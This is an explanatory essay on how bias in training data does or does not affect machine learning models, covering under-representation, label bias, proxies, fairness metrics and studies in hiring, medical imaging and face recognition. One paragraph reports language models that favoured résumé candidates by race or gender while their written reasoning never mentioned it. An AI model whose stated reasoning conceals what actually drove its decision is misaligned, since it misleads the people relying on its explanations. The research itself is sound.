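# When Bias in Training Data Affects an AI System's Outputs and Explanations

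## What is dataset bias, and what does it mean for it to have an effect?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Someone collects past cases, called the training data, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its answers fit them. The model then gives answers about new cases. Each training case has features, which describe it (an applicant's test scores, the pixels of an X-ray), and a label, which is the recorded answer (invited or rejected, ill or healthy). The people or cases the model is later used on are its deployment population.

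Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the training data and the deployment population, or between the training data and the standard of correctness that the system's use requires. When a system treats one group worse than another, people usually blame biased data, and they are often right. But some biases don't change a model's answers, and a small flaw in the data can do a lot of damage in some settings.

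Statisticians use the word "bias" differently. The bias of an estimator is the gap between the value it gives on average, over many random samples, and the true value, so it is a property of a formula. Suppose someone wants the average height in a town and measures the members of the local basketball club. The sample mean is an unbiased estimator, but the answer is still far too high because basketball players tend to be tall. An estimator can also be biased when the sample is random. The variance formula that divides by n gives on average only (n − 1)/n of the true variance, which is 10% too low for ten people chosen at random from the town.

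Bias is also different from unfairness. In *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) use "bias" only for systematic error. On their definition, a real, well-measured difference between two populations is not bias, even if it is unfair to the people concerned. They also separate bias from random error, which shrinks as the sample grows, whereas collecting more data from the same source does not reduce systematic error.

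### Kinds of bias, and where they enter

Under-representation means that a group has a smaller share of the training data than of the deployment population. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give the example of data collected through smartphone apps, which will include too few older people because fewer of them own smartphones. Label bias means that the recorded answers are wrong more often, or wrong in one direction, for one group. If a factory watches one group of workers more closely than the rest, it will record more mistakes for that group even when everyone works equally well. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably in the deployment population. For example, if photographers only went to the harbour on sunny days, boats would usually appear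 with blue sky in their images, although boats also sail in the rain.

Historical bias is harder to define because the data can be perfectly accurate. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. Should an image search for "CEO" return 5% women? Suresh and Guttag treat this as a question about harm that the people affected should help decide, and they count the disparity as a source of bias. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski presumably would not, if the 5% is correct. The disagreement shrinks once the use is specified, since the 5% figure is the right standard for a statistician counting chief executives but not for a careers website that wants to show who could do the job.

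In *Understanding Bias in Machine Learning*, Gu and Oelke (2019) write that bias enters a model through its data. Suresh and Guttag think this puts too much emphasis on the data. The 2021 revision of their *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* lists seven sources of bias, three of which concern the data: the state of the world (historical bias), the sampling of cases, and the choice and measurement of features and labels. The other four arise later. A developer may fit one model to groups that need different ones, choose a training objective that sacrifices accuracy on rare cases, or test on a benchmark that leaves out people the model will be used on. An institution may also use the model for something other than its purpose, as when a court uses a score for the risk of reoffending to set the length of a sentence.

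Such a list is useful because a remedy has to act on the step that caused the problem. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that the training data has too few examples, adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more data on women, but his model doesn't improve, because its labels are human ratings and the new ratings are biased against women in the same way as the old ones.

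Sampling can also cause problems when a group's share of the training data matches its share of the people the model will serve. If pregnant people make up 5% of both the patients and the training data, the model still has few examples of them to learn from, and Suresh and Guttag expect it to be less reliable for them.

### A hiring model with planted biases

Gu and Oelke built an artificial case in which they knew the right answer for every applicant, which is rarely possible with real data. A fictional IT department scores applicants from 0 to 1 in four skills: statistics, Python, Matlab and Pytorch (a software toolkit for building neural networks). It invites everyone who scores above 0.7 in any two of them. It also records each applicant's university but ignores it. A few years later, the department trains a neural network on its old decisions to automate the sorting.

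Suppose Pytorch was so new when the department collected its data that no applicant had scored above 0.7 in it. Many applicants now score above that. The network leans strongly towards rejecting most applicants who are good at Python and Pytorch and weak at the other two skills, even though they qualify under the department's rule. Applicants with a different pair of strong skills have a much better chance of being accepted.

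To see what the outputs depended on, Gu and Oelke used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and gives each feature a percentage share of the responsibility for one output, called its relevance. The result is a feature attribution, a type of post hoc explanation, which is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces afterwards. Skills generally received more relevance the higher an applicant scored in them, but changing the Pytorch score altered that skill's relevance far less. Changing the university had almost no effect.

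They then introduced a different bias. Only a few universities had taught both statistics and Python, the two skills the department wanted most, so most of the past applicants who were strong in both came from University10, and some from University9 and University3. The network learned to fit the past decisions partly by skill and partly by university. Among new applicants with high scores in just those two skills, it clearly recommended the ones from University10 and many from University9 and University3, but tentatively rejected those from elsewhere. The relevance scores for university, which had been very low before, were now substantial, and were highest for University10, where the correlation in the training data was strongest. University had become a shortcut, meaning a feature the model relies on because it is spuriously correlated with the label and easy to use.

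Not all of the network's odd outputs came from bias in the dataset. It gave low marks to some applicants with two high scores, even though the department had invited every such applicant in the training data. It also treated a Python score as more relevant than an equal score in another skill, and Gu and Oelke give no reason for this.

Their last experiment is, I think, the most instructive, though they make little of it.

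Gu and Oelke's last experiment is perhaps the most instructive, though they give it little emphasis. The department invites 10% of its applicants, both in the old data and now, so on this point the training data match the deployment population exactly. The network still rejects too many people. When a model is unsure about a case, it will be right more often if it gives the more common answer, here rejection. When Gu and Oelke changed the training data to half invitations and half rejections, the data no longer matched the population, but the share of invitations came close to the correct 10%. The network still got some individuals wrong.

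Gu and Oelke conclude that a model does not automatically pick up every bias in its training data. Relationships in real data are more complicated than in their example, and a bias may be too weak to take effect. Their example can't show how often that happens, because they made each bias strong enough to see.

### Measuring a difference between groups

If a model selects 80 of 100 qualified men and 60 of 100 qualified women, its true positive rate, the share of real positive cases that it finds, is 0.80 for men and 0.60 for women. The equal opportunity gap is the difference, 0.20. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the historically disadvantaged group's rate from the advantaged group's, so a positive gap means that qualified members of the disadvantaged group are less likely to be selected. The measure does not count unqualified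 people whom the model selects.

It also depends on knowing who is qualified. Suppose recruiters recorded only 60 of the 100 qualified women as qualified, and the model picks out 48 of those 60 and none of the other 40. Anyone who trusts the records will calculate a rate of 48/60 = 0.80, the same as for men, and report no gap. The real rate is 48/100 = 0.48. A test set with the same label bias as the training data can therefore hide the gap that the test is meant to detect.

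Many models return a score, and someone then chooses a cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how good the scores are, whatever the cut-off. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two qualified applicants score 0.9 and 0.4, and three unqualified ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a qualified applicant with an unqualified one. The qualified applicant scores higher in five of them (all but 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.35 raises the true positive rate from 0.5 to 1 but doesn't change the AUC.

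The same measure can also show how well the features predict a person's group. A feature that predicts the group, as a first name predicts gender, is called a proxy. Researchers train a second classifier to predict the group from the model's inputs, and call its AUC the subgroup separability. Ceccon and colleagues measured a separability of 0.998 for gender in chest X-rays.

### Where an effect can stop

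A bias in the data can show up in the model's logic, its output, the outcome or the explanation. The logic is which features the output depends on, and how. The output is what the model returns, and the outcome is what happens to people once someone acts on it. The explanation is an account of why the model returned that output, given either by a separate method or in the model's own written reasoning. Data shape the logic, the logic produces the output, and the output contributes to the outcome, but a bias can disappear at any of these steps. An explanation can also fail to show a bias that is present.

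Sometimes the model's logic hardly changes. Ceccon and colleagues took Folktables, a dataset for predicting whether someone has a job, and removed everyone outside the white majority from the training data. They tested the model on a sample that still included these people. The equal opportunity gap was 0.05 both before and after the removal. Strictly, this is evidence about outputs, but a change of logic that mattered to this group should have changed its true positive rate, which stayed the same. The features probably relate to employment in much the same way in both groups.

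A model can also carry information about a group without using it. A neural network turns its input into a set of internal features, and a last layer weighs these to produce the output. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined a test from an earlier study of race in medical images. In this test, researchers freeze a network trained to detect disease, give it a new last layer, and see whether that layer can learn to predict the patient's race. If it can, the features contain information about race, but the original last layer may not use it. The paper gives the example of a model that sorts pictures by colour without using shape, even though a new layer could tell the shapes apart from the model's internal features.

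The hiring network is an example of how bias in a model's logic can leave an output unchanged. The network did use the applicant's university, but a degree from University10 was not enough on its own to earn a recommendation. It would still not recommend a University10 graduate whose scores were all poor.

How people will use an output is harder to predict. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool gives call workers a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to a child, and the workers help decide whether to investigate. For a time, a software fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The errors did not come from dataset bias, and many were mild, but the case shows that a faulty output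 does not always lead to a faulty outcome.

Whether the tool makes racial disparities better or worse depends on what it is compared with. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) compares workers' decisions with the algorithm alone, and credits the workers with reducing the disparities in its scores. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026) calls that comparison purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to run without people, and instead compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Reports about Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about White children, and the tool reduced that difference by 3.3 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier found no significant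 change, using a shorter period of data. The 2022 and 2026 findings are compatible, because workers may reduce the disparities the tool would produce alone even if the tool also reduces the disparities in workers' decisions.

Human review is not a dependable safeguard against biased AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with recommendations from simulated language models. HR Dive reports that participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices leaned the same way as its recommendations, and when it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. By contrast, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that on a real recruitment platform, recruiters who searched by hand made lists that were fairer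 by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation led to fairer results.

A model's explanations can omit a bias that is visible in its outputs. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. When the instructions included realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before deciding. Karvonen and Marks searched this reasoning for keywords and had another model review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none when they examined one model's reasoning on the 63 résumés where the demographic signal alone had flipped its decision. This is a mismatch between outputs and explanations, but Karvonen and Marks did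 not trace the preference to any dataset.

Nobody can yet predict from a dataset which of these will happen. *Position* (2026), which calls for a science of how models change during training, describes research on bias as largely diagnostic, in that practitioners measure a finished model's bias and try to reduce it but have no theory that predicts the model's behaviour from the properties of its data. There is, though, a good deal of evidence about particular kinds of bias in particular kinds of model. What determines whether a known bias in the data takes effect?

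## Which harms a group more: too few examples of it, or wrong labels?

In experiments that compare the two directly, wrong labels usually harm a group more than too few examples do, but both effects vary greatly between datasets. Too few examples hurt a group when the model must learn patterns specific to that group to predict accurately, and wrong labels hurt most when the model can identify the group's members.

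### When other groups' data are enough

Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan, and repayment depends on income and debt in exactly the same way for customers under 25 as for everyone else. A model trained only on older customers can learn the relationship and apply it to younger ones. Adding a thousand young customers to the training data would help, but no more than adding a thousand older ones.

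This stops working if the relationship differs between the groups. Having no debts may be a good sign in a 50-year-old, who has probably borrowed and repaid, but mean very little in a 20-year-old who has never borrowed. The model can learn that only from data on young customers.

It also stops working if the model is too simple. Suppose that at every age, the risk of default climbs steeply with the first few thousand pounds of debt and then levels off, but the bank fits a straight line. The line will fit best where most of the customers are. If most customers in the data are older and tend to have large debts, while younger ones have small debts, the line will be badly wrong for the young.

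Even a flexible model has trouble with a group when no other data resemble that group's cases. If everyone over 25 in the bank's records earns at least £15,000, a model trained without young customers has to extrapolate to incomes below that.

### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula that covers the whole range between these cases. If the training data contain n examples in total, of which m come from the group, then

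error on the group ≈ σ²/m^p + τ²/n^q + δ

The first term shrinks only with more examples from the group itself, while the second shrinks with more examples of any kind. σ and τ set the sizes of the first and second terms, and the exponents p and q control how quickly they shrink as data is added. δ is the error that remains however much data there is. Each group has its own σ, τ and δ, and the formula applies only once the group has some minimum number of examples.

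If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model can express the true relationship, σ is zero and only the total number of examples matters. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, τ is zero and only the number of examples from the group matters. Rolf and colleagues also analyze an intermediate case, a linear model in which features have the same effects in both groups but each group has its own baseline. The expected squared error is then the noise in the data multiplied by 1 + 1/m, plus a term that depends on the number of features divided by n. Everyone's data help to estimate the features' effects, but only the group's own data help to estimate its baseline. Estimating one baseline doesn't take many examples, and with a hundred from the group, the 1/m adds only 1% to the first term.

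Fitting the formula to real data gives very different results for different tasks. In one of the five datasets, a neural network sorts pictures by whether they show something that moves through the air or over land, and the two groups are animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). The fitted τ is practically zero for both groups, presumably because pictures of planes help little in recognising a bird. With the fitted values, increasing the number of animal pictures from 500 to 5,000 cuts the error on animals from about 20% to 7%, and the number of vehicle pictures makes no difference.

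By contrast, extra examples of a group barely help when a model predicts star ratings from the text of book reviews. With 50,000 reviews in total, raising the number of history reviews from 2,500 to 25,000 lowers the error for history books by only about 0.002 of a star, out of roughly half a star. This is probably because people praise history books and fantasy novels in much the same words. The help between groups can also be one-sided. In a set of skin lesion photographs, pictures of older patients helped with younger ones, but the fit showed almost no help the other way. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different parameter values can fit the same results, so it would be unwise to read much into the exact figures.

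The formula has a consequence that surprised me less the more I thought about diminishing returns.

The best training set for the population as a whole usually contains a larger share of a minority than the population does, because the first few hundred examples of a group reduce its error far more than the same number added to a group that already has thousands. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, both groups have the same σ, and p is 1. Rolf and colleagues show that the average error over everyone is then lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. The square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are in the ratio 1 to 3, so the minority should supply 25% of the examples. If σ is zero for both groups, any mix does equally well.

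The average error changed fairly little across a wide range of group mixes in the training data, but got worse when one group made up nearly all of the data. It rose sharply in the animal and vehicle data once animals fell below 10% of the training pictures, and in the skin data once patients aged 55 and over fell below 20%. Giving a rare group's examples more weight during training helped most when the group was almost absent, but it helped less than a better mix of data would have.

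### Deleting a group, or corrupting its labels

Ceccon and colleagues compared the two problems directly. The earlier example of predicting employment from Folktables was one of eight experiments. The others use these datasets:

- Adult, US census records from which a model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. It appears twice, once with women as the disadvantaged group and once with unmarried and divorced people.
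- Compas, records of criminal defendants, where the favourable answer is that the person will not reoffend within two years.
- Crime, which covers whole communities instead of individuals, and where the favourable answer is a low rate of violent crime.
- German, a set of loan applications.
- NIH, a large collection of chest X-rays.
- Fitzpatrick17k, photographs of skin conditions.

They altered only the training data and tested the models on random samples of the original data. To create under-representation, they deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records. To create label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average equal opportunity gap for logistic regression (a simple weighted sum of features, turned into a probability) on the tabular data and for neural networks on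 the images. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the original gap. The last column gives subgroup separability.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original gap | Group deleted | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, women | 0.01 | 0.06* | 0.09* | 0.48* | 0.998 |
| Adult, unmarried or divorced | 0.36 | 0.29* | 0.43* | 0.63* | 0.989 |
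| Crime, non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67* | 0.985 |
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.21* | 0.21* | 0.55* | 0.935 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.28* | 0.895 |
| German, aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25* | 0.794 |
| Compas, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.694 |
| Folktables, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.682 |

Deleting the group significantly widened the gap in only two cases, NIH and women in Adult. For women in Adult, the gap was still 0.09 after Ceccon and colleagues had deleted 80% of them, so nearly all of the widening came from deleting the last 20%. They don't explain the jump. It may have happened because Adult records whether someone is a husband or a wife. With no women in the training data, the model would have seen almost no wives and would have had no basis for weighting that value.

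In the Adult dataset, deleting unmarried and divorced people from the training data narrowed the equal opportunity gap. The model correctly identified 29% of the high earners among them when they were in the training data and 37% when they weren't. About 45% of the married people in the dataset earn over $50,000, compared with 7% of the others, so a model trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more often. It presumably also predicts high incomes for more low earners, but the equal opportunity gap doesn't count those mistakes.

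Flipped labels did much more damage than missing examples. Flipping all of the women's positive labels in NIH cut the share of women's real conditions that the network found from 44% to 3%. In Adult, flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels widened the gap to 0.21, as much as deleting every woman from the training data. This changed only about 2% of the women's records, because only 11% of the women are high earners.

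When every positive label for Black defendants in Compas was flipped, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants. The gap between the groups barely changed because the model became useless for both. A support vector classifier, another standard type of model, identified none of the non-reoffenders in either group, so its gap was exactly zero. Both groups' results also fell on Folktables, but by less. The true positive rate dropped from 0.79 to 0.66 for non-white people and from 0.83 to 0.75 for white people.

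Ceccon and colleagues go further and argue that when 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. This makes sense if the model can learn the right relationship from other groups' correct labels, but the evidence is thin. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases, but in five of those six the difference was within one standard deviation of zero. The exception is unmarried and divorced people in the Adult dataset, where leaving the group out reduced the gap by 0.13. Doing so reduced the gap by 0.07 even when all the labels were correct, so only about half of the benefit can have come from avoiding wrong labels.

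One standard deviation is a crude test, since an average over ten runs is more precise than a single run. Even allowing for that, only the Adult result clearly favours omission. The Crime and Fitzpatrick17k results are borderline, and the NIH result is the opposite, with the gap widening by 0.03 when women were left out. This evidence doesn't justify dropping a group from a dataset, and Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to neglect inclusion. They suggest that developers keep scarce good data on a disadvantaged group for testing the model, because correct labels matter more for testing than a few extra examples do for training.

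### Why it matters whether the model can recognise the group

In the table, the four cases with the highest separability also have the four widest gaps when all the positive labels are wrong. But there are only eight cases, and they differ in many other ways. A second experiment is more convincing because it changes separability within each dataset. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever feature was most closely correlated with the group. In Adult, going from 13 features to 5 lowered the separability for gender from 0.93 to 0.56, which is close to chance. As separability fell, flipped labels widened the gap less. The same happened in Folktables, but the change was smaller because separability started at only 0.68. Strong proxies therefore amplify label bias. But removing them also discards information about income or employment,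 so the experiment doesn't show that removal is a good remedy.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain the pattern with some elementary probability. Write x for a patient's image, y for the diagnosis and a for the patient's group. The probability that a patient with image x has diagnosis y and belongs to group a is the probability of belonging to the group, p(a|x), times the probability of the diagnosis within that group, p(y|x,a). Every patient belongs to exactly one group, so adding this up over the groups gives the overall probability of the diagnosis:

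p(y|x) = sum over a of p(y|x,a) p(a|x)

A model that fits its training data well will therefore return an average of the groups' answers, weighted by the probability that the image comes from each group. If the image clearly shows which group the patient belongs to, that group's weight is close to 1, and the patient gets the answer for their own group. If the image contains no information about the group, the weights are the groups' shares of the training data, and everyone with similar symptoms gets the same average.

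In a hypothetical dataset of two patient groups, the smaller group makes up 20% of the data, and a quarter of its positive cases are wrongly labelled negative. Among patients whose images indicate a true risk of 0.8, the proportion with a positive label is 0.80 in the larger group but only 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 in the smaller one. A model that can recognise which group a patient belongs to will predict a risk of 0.60 for the smaller group and 0.80 for the larger. A model that can't will predict 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76 for everyone with these images.

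Whether this matters depends on the cut-off. If doctors follow up patients who score above 0.7, the model that recognises the group misses these patients, but the other model finds them. With a cut-off of 0.5, both models find them.

Other patients will still be affected. In the model that recognises the group, a member needs a true risk above 0.67 to pass a cut-off of 0.5, and above 0.93 to pass one of 0.7. In the model that doesn't, everyone needs a true risk above 0.53 for the first cut-off and 0.74 for the second. The harm depends on how many patients fall between the cut-off and the higher true risk needed to pass it. If the disease is so obvious that nearly every patient's true risk is close to 0 or 1, even the recognisable group is harmed little.

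The blend protects the group only because most of the data come from people with correct labels. If the mislabelled group made up 80% of the data, the blended score would be 0.64. At a cut-off of 0.7, the model would then miss patients in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal the problem. This is roughly what happened with Compas, where the model had little information about race and the bad labels affected everyone.

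Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested the idea on eleven combinations of five medical image datasets and groupings by age, sex, race or skin type. Separability ranged from 0.642, for sex in photographs of the retina, to 0.986, for sex in chest X-rays. In each combination, they mislabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all twenty against the original labels.

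No combination with a separability below 0.9 had a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected. The exception was one of the chest X-ray sets when grouped by sex, where accuracy also fell significantly for men, although their labels were correct. Jones and colleagues think the network learned a separate rule for each sex, so it had fewer examples from which to learn the rule for men.

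The boundary at 0.9 is less informative than it looks, because all six combinations above it are chest X-rays and all five below it are photographs of skin or retinas. Each chest X-ray set has over 120,000 images, while the other sets have between 420 and about 16,000, so a real effect is easier to detect in the X-rays. The X-ray sets also contain far more disease, with 91% of the women's images positive in one of them, compared with 12% in one of the skin sets. A model that missed a quarter of the positive cases would lose 23 percentage points of accuracy on the first group of women and 3 on the second, regardless of separability.

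The results for Fitzpatrick17k also suggest caution. Jones and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on this collection, at a separability of 0.891. Ceccon and colleagues used the same collection, at a separability of 0.895, and found that flipping 20% of the positive labels significantly lowered the true positive rate for dark skin, from 0.61 to 0.53. The findings don't strictly conflict, because the two teams divided the skin types differently and probably predicted different things. But accuracy can stay high despite missed cases when most people are healthy, and a separability just under 0.9 doesn't guarantee that wrong labels will be harmless.

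Jones and colleagues also tested their networks with the method that Glocker and colleagues had examined, in which a new last layer is trained to predict the group. Among the networks trained on damaged labels, the more information the images contained about the group, the more of it the network encoded. There was no significant relationship among the networks trained on the original labels. The formula would lead us to expect this, because information about the group helps a network reproduce errors in one group's labels, but may not improve its predictions when the labels are equally good for everyone.

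### A group can be recognisable without needing its own data

Even when a model can identify a group from its input, a shortage of examples may not harm that group. Jones and colleagues could tell from chest X-rays in the MIMIC collection whether a patient was 60 or over, with an AUC of 0.93. But *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained to detect fluid around the lungs in MIMIC images did equally well on older patients whether or not the final stage of its training included any. This may be because the signs of fluid look similar in old and young patients, even though their chests look different.

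Alloula and colleagues first trained each model on a random sample of the data. They then retrained its last layer on eleven mixtures of the same size, raising a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Some groups gained nothing from more examples. The largest effect was in a collection of skin images from several sources, where the model was almost 10% less accurate on one source if the retraining had included no images from it.

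The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from extra examples. Some groups gained nothing even though they were rare in the first stage of training or the model performed badly on them. Whether a group had unusually many or few positive cases did not predict the benefit either.

A better predictor was how much the model's internal features differed between groups among cases with the same label. Alloula and colleagues measured this by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of feature values. It is 0 if the groups' features have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. They proved that if the distance is at most ε, changing the mix of groups in the retraining data can't change the accuracy on either group by more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With a distance of 0.02 and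 no change in overall accuracy, neither group's accuracy can change by more than 4 percentage points.

This is because the last layer's only input is the internal features. If the features of ill patients are nearly the same in both groups, and so are those of healthy patients, then any rule based on the features must perform nearly as well on one group as on the other. The proof assumes that the features stay fixed during retraining.

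In one experiment, models classified handwritten digits as odd or even, with half of the digits coloured red and half green. A model whose last layer was retrained only on red digits was just as accurate on green ones, since colour has nothing to do with whether a number is even. When the retraining left out the digits on one side of five, accuracy on them dropped sharply, because examples of a 2 don't help a model classify an 8. The groups were equally common in the first stage of training, and the model had been equally accurate on them before the retraining.

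This fits the earlier argument about when other groups' data are enough, but it is more useful for deciding what data to collect, because the distance can be measured beforehand. Alloula and colleagues tested this on two large radiology models that other teams had trained on more than a million images. The models' internal features separated images less by age, ethnicity and gender than by type of procedure or X-ray angle. As predicted, balancing the retraining data by gender or race made little difference, while balancing it by procedure or angle raised average accuracy by two or three percentage points.

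These results probably understate the effect of leaving a group out entirely, because the models had already been trained on every group in the first stage. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch or retrained every layer, the same pattern held, but some effects were up to ten times as large. They also caution that a finding about white and non-white patients is weak evidence about the many groups within the non-white category.

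### Faces and chest X-rays

The best-known argument that representation matters comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that the systems were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong about more than 30% of darker-skinned women. After the audit, the companies it named updated their systems and greatly reduced the differences in accuracy. Rolf and colleagues add that companies collected more data on the groups their systems had done badly on, which often raised overall accuracy too.

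It is unclear whether missing data caused the original errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) points out that the audit measured the errors without investigating their cause, although common training sets did consist largely of light-skinned celebrities. The later improvement doesn't show the cause either, since companies can change their models and their data at the same time.

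A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, trained a face recognition network on equal numbers of people from four groups, which the dataset labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They also trained four more networks, each without one of the groups. The networks had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Leaving out the African group lowered accuracy on African faces from 92.92% to 80.25%, nearly tripling the error rate. The reduced training set was a quarter smaller, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

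Deletion does much more damage here than in the employment data, possibly because recognising a person depends on small differences between similar faces, and the differences that distinguish people in one group may be less useful in another. Huber and colleagues found some support for this. They removed coarse or fine visual patterns from the photographs, one band at a time, and measured how much the network's similarity score changed. Different bands mattered for different groups, and the differences were larger in the networks trained without one of the groups.

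Equal numbers of examples from each category may still not be enough. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that faces within a category don't contribute equally to a model's ability to tell people in that category apart, and proposes balancing the data with continuous scores instead of a few fixed labels.

More recently, *SynthFaces* (2026) compared a network trained on a demographically balanced dataset with one trained on an existing dataset. With both set to allow one false match in a thousand, the error rate of the racial group with the most errors was on average 1.097 times that of the group with the fewest for the balanced dataset, and 1.531 times for the existing one. The balanced dataset also gave lower overall accuracy. The ratio can fall because the worst-served group does better or because the best-served group does worse, so a lower ratio alone doesn't show that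 any group benefited. The datasets also differ in more than their balance, so the difference in ratios may not be due to balance alone.

Chest X-rays are a harder case, because the studies disagree about how much representation matters. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 conditions in the NIH images. They varied the proportion of women while keeping the total number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. Networks trained only on men had a lower AUC on women, and vice versa. Even when a sex made up 25% of the training data, the average AUC on that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. An even split did as well for each sex as training on that sex alone.

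Ceccon and colleagues used the same collection and found only a small effect when they deleted all the women. However, they measured the equal opportunity gap, while Larrazabal and colleagues measured the AUC for each sex. The gap understates the damage if a network gets worse at finding illness in both sexes. That happened here, as the true positive rate fell from 0.44 to 0.39 for women and from 0.46 to 0.45 for men.

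Some of the disagreement may come from the data. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, found that a few patients in the NIH collection had up to 184 images each, which gives those patients a large influence on the result. They repeated the analysis with one image per patient, using training sets with no women, half women or only women. The proportion of women still affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but it didn't explain all of the differences between the sexes. For collapsed lungs, networks did better on men in the NIH images even when trained only on images of women. In another collection, CheXpert, they did better on women.

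That reversal makes anatomy unlikely to be the main cause. Other researchers had suggested that breast tissue causes the gap by obscuring part of the lungs, but cropping the breasts out of the images did not close it. Weng and colleagues then trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other. The gap was large only when the test images came from NIH, whichever collection the network was trained on.

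Weng and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they found signs of widespread labelling errors, especially in NIH. The labels in these collections come from software that reads radiologists' reports and can mistake "no change from previous" for a healthy result, even if the previous X-ray showed disease. Performance was considerably worse when they picked each patient's single image at random than when they preferred images with a positive label, which suggests that many images labelled healthy showed disease. They did not test whether these errors are more common for one sex. If they are, part of the measured gap between men and women comes from the labels, and adding more X-rays of women labelled by the same software would not remove that part.

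## Do biased past decisions always produce a biased model?

No. If past decisions only determine which cases have labels, more prejudice against a group can make the model more favourable to that group. But a model that learns to imitate the decisions inherits their prejudice.

Most people expect a model trained on prejudiced people's decisions to be prejudiced too, an idea known as "bias in, bias out." *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) tests this idea with a mathematical model of police searches. The experiments described so far deleted a group's records or changed its labels. In the paper's model, every label is correct, and prejudice affects only which people have labels.

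### Labels that depend on a decision

Police officers find out whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband, such as drugs or a weapon, only if they search the person. Data like these have selective labels, meaning they contain the true answer only for cases that an earlier decision-maker picked. Similarly, a bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a college sees the grades only of students it admits. In bail cases, judges' past decisions hide the outcomes that a risk score is meant to predict, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. For example, a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss a court date, so nobody learns whether that person would have missed it if released.

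Rambachan and Roth make two further assumptions. The first is that the officers have a taste for discrimination, an idea that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. This means they act as if searching a Black pedestrian brought them an extra reward, whatever the chance of finding something. The second is that the officers see things that the data leave out, such as how nervous someone looks.

Write q for the probability that a person is carrying contraband, given everything the officer can see. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, every search costs c, and searching a Black pedestrian brings an extra τ. The officer searches whenever the expected reward covers the cost:

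- a white pedestrian if q ≥ c
- a Black pedestrian if q ≥ c − τ

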